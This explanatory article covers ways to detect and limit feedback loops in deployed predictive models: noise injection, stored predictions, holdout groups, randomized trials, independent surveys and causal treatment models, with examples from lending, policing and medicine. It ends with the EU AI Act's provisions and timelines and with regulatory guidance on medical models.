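Each Bitcoin bet closed at a set time and depended on a single price, so researchers knew where to look for manipulation. A company that runs many predictive models often doesn't know how its predictions might affect its own data. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a search engine with a model that rates how "newsy" each result is. The model has learned that news gets many clicks. If the search engine features the results with high ratings, those results get more clicks, and their ratings rise further.

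If engineers knew that this was the only path, they could run a small experiment in which they stopped featuring results and see whether the ratings fell. But in a large company many models use one another's outputs, and nobody can list every path in advance. Switching off the whole predictor is difficult too, because other software relies on it and may not work properly without it.

### Adding noise to the predictions

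Wager and colleagues propose adding a small random number to each prediction before anyone uses it, and recording that number. A page's predictions today and tomorrow are almost always correlated because popular pages tend to stay popular, so this correlation is not evidence of feedback. The random number, however, is unrelated to the page. If pages that got a positive number later have higher predictions than pages that got a negative one, the predictions must be affecting the data.

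Suppose a video site randomly adds or subtracts half a minute from the predicted watch times of 10,000 videos. If the feedback strength *b* is 0.9, the next predictions for the raised videos will be 0.9 minutes higher on average than those for the lowered ones. The site can estimate *b* by regressing the new predictions on the noise, with a standard error of

(standard deviation of new predictions)/(standard deviation of noise × √number of videos).

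If the new predictions have a standard deviation of 5 minutes, the standard error is 5/(0.5 × 100), or 0.1. Most of that variation comes from lasting differences between videos, which the old predictions already capture. If the site first subtracts the values expected from the old predictions, and the remainder has a standard deviation of 1 minute, the standard error falls to 0.02. Without this step, the site would need 250,000 videos to reach the same precision. Halving the noise would disturb users less but require four times as many videos for the same precision.

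The method can also fit a curve instead of a straight line, which matters when feedback jumps at a threshold. But it shows only how feedback differs between higher and lower predictions, so it would miss the effect if publishing the predictions raised every later prediction by the same amount. An organization also learns nothing about decisions that the noise is too small to change. A lender that adds two percentage points of noise learns about applicants close to its cutoff, but not about those far below it, whom it refuses with or without the noise.

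Wager and colleagues tried the method on a classifier in use at a search engine. Its engineers were about to connect it more closely to other predictive systems and wanted early warning of any harmful loop. The pilot was a simulation and added no noise to live predictions. The researchers took about 100,000 records from the logs, fitted the model to half of them, and simulated feedback in the other half over five periods. The feedback came from about half a dozen rules, each of which raised one of the model's input features in the next period if that feature was already high and the prediction was above 50%. The noise was small, typically moving a prediction of 50% by about 2.5 points.

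The method recovered the approximate shape of the feedback, even though the rules broke one of its assumptions and the average effect was well within the classifier's ordinary noise. However, the researchers did specify where a jump was expected. The pilot is good evidence that the statistics work on realistic data, but on a live site the effects might appear more slowly or spread from one search result to another.

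### What stored predictions can reveal

An organization that has never added noise may still be able to learn from its records if it stored each prediction with the person's features and outcome. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proposes training a second model to predict the outcome from the features and the stored prediction. A lender could then estimate how borrowers would fare under a new scoring model before using it.

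This fails in general if the stored prediction is a fixed function of the features. Suppose a lender gives each applicant a debt score from 0 to 1, predicts a default risk of 40% times that score, and charges more interest when the predicted risk is higher. Applicants with a score of 0.5 have a predicted risk of 20%, and 20% of them default. At least three explanations fit all the lender's records.

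| Explanation | Defaults at a predicted risk of 20% | Defaults if the lender lowers the prediction to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Only debt matters (40% × debt score) | 20% | 20% |
| Both matter (20% × debt score + half the predicted risk) | 20% | 15% |
| Only the prediction matters | 20% | 10% |

More loans of the same kind wouldn't help, because two applicants with the same debt always get the same prediction. In a simulation of this situation, the second model attributed everything to the stored prediction. Under a new scoring model, it then did worse than a model that ignored stored predictions.

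Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three conditions that can separate the two effects. One is randomness in the predictions, which some organizations already add to protect privacy. The lender can then compare similar people who received different predictions, though it learns only about predictions that those people had some chance of receiving. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that regulation currently prevents lenders from setting interest rates at random to learn about repayment.

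Lenders commonly sort applicants into risk bands, so people just above and just below a boundary are nearly alike but pay different rates. If 9% of those just below the boundary default and 12% of those just above it do, being placed in the higher band probably causes the extra three percentage points. Applying that figure to people far from the boundary requires assuming that the effect of the band adds to the effect of debt.

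The remaining condition is that the scoring model depends on the features in a more complicated way than the outcomes directly do. For example, if the direct effect of debt on defaults is a straight line but the model's predictions curve upward, a matching curve in the outcomes shows that the predictions influenced them. A lender would have to be confident that the direct effect is a straight line, so this condition is the weakest basis for a decision about real borrowers.

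In simulations based on census data, each of these conditions was enough for the second model to predict outcomes accurately under a new scoring model, and even a little randomness helped considerably. The simulations assumed that one person's prediction affects only that person's outcome. This assumption is reasonable for many loans but wrong for a song chart, where promoting one song takes listeners from another. Storing predictions is still worth the small expense, because an organization that discards them can't use any of these methods later.

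### Estimating feedback from two retrainings

In Hardt's model of retraining, a site can estimate the feedback strength, *b*, from its successive predictions alone. For the video with a signal of 10 minutes, an initial prediction of 20, *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.9, the first retraining lowers the prediction to 19.0 and the second to 18.1. Each change is *b* times the one before, so the site can calculate *b* as 0.9/1.0, or 0.9. The part of the watch time that doesn't depend on the model is then 19.0 − 0.9 × 20, or 1 minute, and the predictions will settle at 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10 minutes. The site could adopt that prediction immediately instead of retraining 29 times to get close to it.

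The calculation assumes that nothing else changes. Suppose the video loses some of its appeal between the two retrainings, so that the part that doesn't depend on the model falls from 1.0 to 0.8 minutes.

| | Appeal stays the same | Appeal falls |
|---|---|---|
| Successive predictions | 20, 19.0, 18.1 | 20, 19.0, 17.9 |
| Changes | −1.0, −0.9 | −1.0, −1.1 |
| Estimated feedback strength | 0.9 | 1.1 |
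| Estimated stable prediction | 10 | 30 |
| True stable prediction | 10 | 8 |

If a video loses 12 seconds of watch time, the site wrongly concludes that errors grow with each retraining and that the video's stable prediction is 30 minutes, when it is heading for 8. Hardt shows that when the signal or the feedback changes over time, the site can't get *b* from the ratio of successive changes unless it knows something about how the signal or feedback is changing. Adding random noise avoids this problem because a general loss of appeal affects the raised and lowered videos equally and drops out of the comparison.

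The calculation also works only while predictions are still changing. At a stable point both changes are zero, so their ratio is undefined, and near a stable point the ratio mostly reflects chance. The calculation is therefore no use for an error that has already settled, such as the benefits office's 60/40 split of inspections. The office could instead change the split to 65/35 and check whether recorded fraud shifted too. On average it would, but with only 20 cases a round, chance could hide such a small shift for dozens of rounds.

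### Holdout groups

Discarding some patrol records, lending to some applicants a model would refuse, and shuffling search results each interrupt one kind of loop. A more general remedy is a holdout group. For as long as the system is in use, staff handle a random share of cases as if the score didn't exist. The holdout group can block all three routes for those cases, since the score doesn't affect who gets checked, what happens to them or what they see.

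The benefits office could reserve 40 of its 200 inspections each round for files drawn at random from all claimants. After ten rounds it would have inspected about 200 random files from each group and found about 20 cases of fraud in each. Those results would easily refute a model that rates group A 25 times as risky as group B. If the model were useful, and 15% of the files it selected contained fraud instead of 10%, the office would find two fewer cases a round by inspecting the random files.

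A holdout also supplies data from outside the loop. In the theory of partially performative prediction, such data make retraining more likely to converge. But the office has to record which cases belong to the holdout and test each new model on them separately. If it pooled them with the rest, the 160 targeted inspections would still dominate the records. The algorithm can also affect the holdout indirectly. Someone who sees no music chart may still hear the top song from friends, and a doctor who has used a model for a year may treat patients without a score much as the model would have recommended.

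The ethical objection to a holdout is that it may deny people something valuable. In the earlier example, a preventive drug cut the high-risk group's heart attack rate from 40% to 15%. If ten of these patients were held out and not given the drug, we would expect 4 heart attacks among them instead of 1.5.

One reply is that doctors who don't see the score can still prescribe the drug when they think a patient needs it. A holdout is also easiest to justify while nobody knows whether acting on the score helps. Once the benefit is clear, the hospital should shrink the holdout or limit it to borderline cases, even though it will then have less evidence about later versions of the model. Random inspections burden people who have given no cause for suspicion, but selection by an untested score may do that too, and it burdens the same people repeatedly.

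### Trials that compare outcomes

When using a model for one patient can affect others, it helps to randomize whole wards or hospitals, as in the cluster-randomized trials that van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer for evaluating medical models. Researchers then compare patient outcomes with and without the model. Comparing outcomes before and after the model is introduced is less reliable, because other treatments and policies may have changed at the same time.

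In the radiotherapy example, a trial would find 40% survival at centers that used the model and 50% at the others, whereas comparing AUCs would favor the harmful policy. The trial addresses the outcome route. The loop continues at the centers that use the model, but the trial's result gives them a reason to withdraw it, and the other centers supply outcomes that the model hasn't influenced.

Such trials need many patients. Detecting a fall in survival from 50% to 40% with the usual statistical standards takes about 390 patients on each side if researchers randomize individuals. Randomizing whole wards takes more, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes and so each adds less information. With 50 patients per ward and a correlation of 0.02 between patients on a ward, the trial would need about 770 patients, or 16 wards, on each side. Balcarcel and colleagues add that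 planning, running and publishing a trial can take several years, by which time the hospital's patients, its treatments or the model itself may have changed. A trial of one version provides little evidence about a version retrained on later data.

Balcarcel and colleagues also warn that a trial may be unethical. Patients on the comparison wards miss out if the model helps, while patients on the other wards suffer if it does harm, and they may have had no say in which ward they joined. But a hospital that introduces an untested model everywhere exposes all its patients to the risk of harm without learning whether any occurred. Researchers can set rules in advance for ending the trial early. If a hospital can't train all its wards at once, it can introduce the model to them in random order, so that every ward eventually gets it and the later ones serve as a comparison until then. This argument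 for a trial is much weaker if good evidence already favors the model.

### Measuring outcomes another way

If predictions mainly affect what staff notice, an organization can measure the outcome in a way that its predictions don't influence. The survey of crime victims in Bogotá provided an alternative to police reports, and the national drug survey behind the Oakland study provided one to drug records. Because researchers choose whom to survey without looking at the forecast, extra patrols in an area don't add respondents there.

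Surveys that measure crime precisely in each district are expensive. If 18% of a district's residents have been victims of crime, measuring that share to within two percentage points takes about 1,400 interviews. Covering all 19 Bogotá districts with similar precision would take roughly 27,000, and the city would have to repeat them to keep up with changes in crime. It would be cheaper for a police department to check its model with an occasional survey than to train the model on survey data.

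A survey withholds no service and randomizes nobody's treatment, so the usual ethical objection hardly applies. But it asks people about private and sometimes painful events, which is a reason to make it voluntary and to keep the answers from anyone who might act against a respondent. Even a confidential survey would measure benefit fraud poorly, because few people would admit to it. The office would do better with random inspections.

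Independent measurement can't undo a change in the outcome itself. If a high interest rate causes a borrower to default, a survey will correctly record the default. If patrols have driven crime into the next district, a survey will correctly record more victims there.

### Predicting what an action would change

Most medical models estimate what will happen to a patient under whatever treatment such patients have usually received. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend considering models that instead estimate the outcome under a specific treatment. Doctors can then compare the estimates for each option and treat the patients who would benefit most.

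| Patients | Survival with radiotherapy | Survival without it | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumors | 60% | 60% | None |
| Fast-growing tumors | 40% | 20% | 20 points |

A center using these estimates would give radiotherapy to the patients with fast-growing tumors. If it had already stopped treating them, their deaths would lower the estimate for survival without radiotherapy, not the estimate for survival with it. This interrupts the outcome route because retraining would no longer count an untreated patient's death as evidence that the patient was beyond help.

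The estimates need data on both options. Randomized trials are the best source, but a trial must record enough about each patient to show who benefits. With ordinary hospital records, researchers must assume they know every important reason why doctors treated some patients and not others. Suppose 100 patients all have fast-growing tumors, and a drug does nothing for them. Fifty are fit, with a 50% chance of survival, and 50 are frail, with a 10% chance. Doctors give the drug to 40 of the fit patients and 10 of the frail ones. On average, 21 of the 50 treated patients and 9 of the 50 untreated patients survive. If the records don't show who was frail, the useless drug appears to raise survival from 18% to 42%.

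The model will also become outdated if the hospital always follows it. As in the ECMO scenario, the hospital would get no new evidence about how the patients it refuses would do with treatment, so it would still have to treat some of them or use results from a hospital that does.

Randomizing the treatment to get this evidence means chance decides who goes without treatment. That is hard to defend if doctors already know the treatment works. When they don't know, or when there are too few machines for everyone who might benefit, a lottery may be at least as fair as a cutoff based on an unreliable estimate.

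### What EU law requires in December 2026

The EU AI Act's main rule on feedback loops, Article 15(4), covers high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after they go on the market or into service (European Commission, *Article 15*). Developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs will affect later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must address any such loop with "appropriate mitigation measures". High-risk systems include many used in policing, employment and credit, and some medical devices.

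The wording fits a system that updates itself while in use. It much less clearly covers a model that staff retrain by hand and release as a new version, as Rotterdam did each year, although the loop is the same. A regulator might argue that yearly retraining on a system's own results counts as continuing to learn. That argument wouldn't apply to the first radiotherapy model, which causes harm without any retraining. The rule also doesn't cover ordinary music rankings, which aren't high-risk systems.

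Other parts of Article 15 may fill some of the gap. High-risk systems must perform consistently throughout their lifecycle and be as resilient as possible to errors, including errors that arise from their interaction with people. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, treat feedback loops as one cause of the data shifts that such robustness should guard against. But they point out that the Act doesn't define "lifecycle" or "consistent" performance, or explain what part accuracy should play in measuring robustness. A self-confirming model could look very consistent because its predictions keep coming true.

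Nolte and colleagues note that a system's provider, usually the company that develops it, must comply with Article 15. But the police department or hospital that uses the system decides what to do with its predictions, and so controls much of the loop. *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen, 2025) argues that such predictions create new responsibilities for developers, users and regulators.

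None of the Article 15 duties applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days before that date.

| Rule in the AI Act | Date |
|---|---|
| Ban on some individual crime predictions | In force since February 2, 2025 |
| Wider permission to use sensitive data to find and correct bias | In force since July 27, 2026 |
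| Article 15 for listed uses such as policing, employment and credit | From December 2, 2027 |
| Article 15 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | From August 2, 2028 |
| Deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | August 2, 2030 |

The delay matters most for systems already in use. A high-risk system that reaches the market before its starting date falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities and their suppliers must comply by August 2030 regardless, but a private bank could keep using an older credit model indefinitely. It is unclear whether merely retraining that model on new data would count as a significant design change.

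The permission to use sensitive data is the only new provision that concerns feedback loops and already applies. It lets more organizations process information such as ethnicity or health when they strictly need it to find and correct certain harmful biases, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". It comes with strict safeguards and does not require organizations to look for bias. As of December 2026, the Act does not yet require them to prevent biased loops either.

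Even a provider that wanted to comply early would have little official guidance on what counts as appropriate mitigation. The EU leaves such details to technical standards, and a company that follows them can presume it meets the corresponding requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published the standard on quality management and were still developing the rest.

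#### The ban on some crime predictions

Article 5 of the Act bans systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime *solely* from profiling or an assessment of their personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity.

The ban can stop some loops in which a person's score leads to arrests that raise the next score. But it applies whether or not a prediction creates such a loop, and it doesn't cover systems that predict where crime will happen. A program like PredPol could send patrols to the same neighborhood for years without violating the ban, as long as it made no predictions about individuals.

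### Guidance on medical models

The official guidance that van Amsterdam and colleagues found too focused on predictive performance consists of two sets of principles from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a paper from the European Medicines Agency. The FDA's approach covers a product's whole life and lets a developer describe certain future updates in the original application to avoid seeking new approval for each one. The FDA's principles at least mention monitoring for safety, but the European paper's recommendations on monitoring don't.

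Guidelines for reporting research have a similar gap. Balcarcel and colleagues note that TRIPOD+AI, which covers studies of prediction models, doesn't require researchers to report how predictions and the treatments that follow might affect a model's later performance. They propose real-time audits, monitoring after deployment and regular recalibration, which adjusts a model to bring its predictions back into line with observed outcomes.

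Recalibration can work against the other two proposals. At the radiotherapy center, it would erase the gap between predicted and actual survival that could have alerted an auditor. A hospital should therefore find out why predictions and outcomes have diverged before it adjusts the model.

Detecting the loop requires knowing how treatment has changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that regulators may sometimes need to require monitoring of treatment decisions and patient outcomes, including outcomes in groups chosen beforehand. At the radiotherapy center, such records would show that the share of patients with fast-growing tumors who got treatment had fallen from 100% to zero as their survival halved. Balcarcel and colleagues also recommend measuring how often staff follow a model's advice, which helps a hospital tell successful prevention from a real loss of accuracy.
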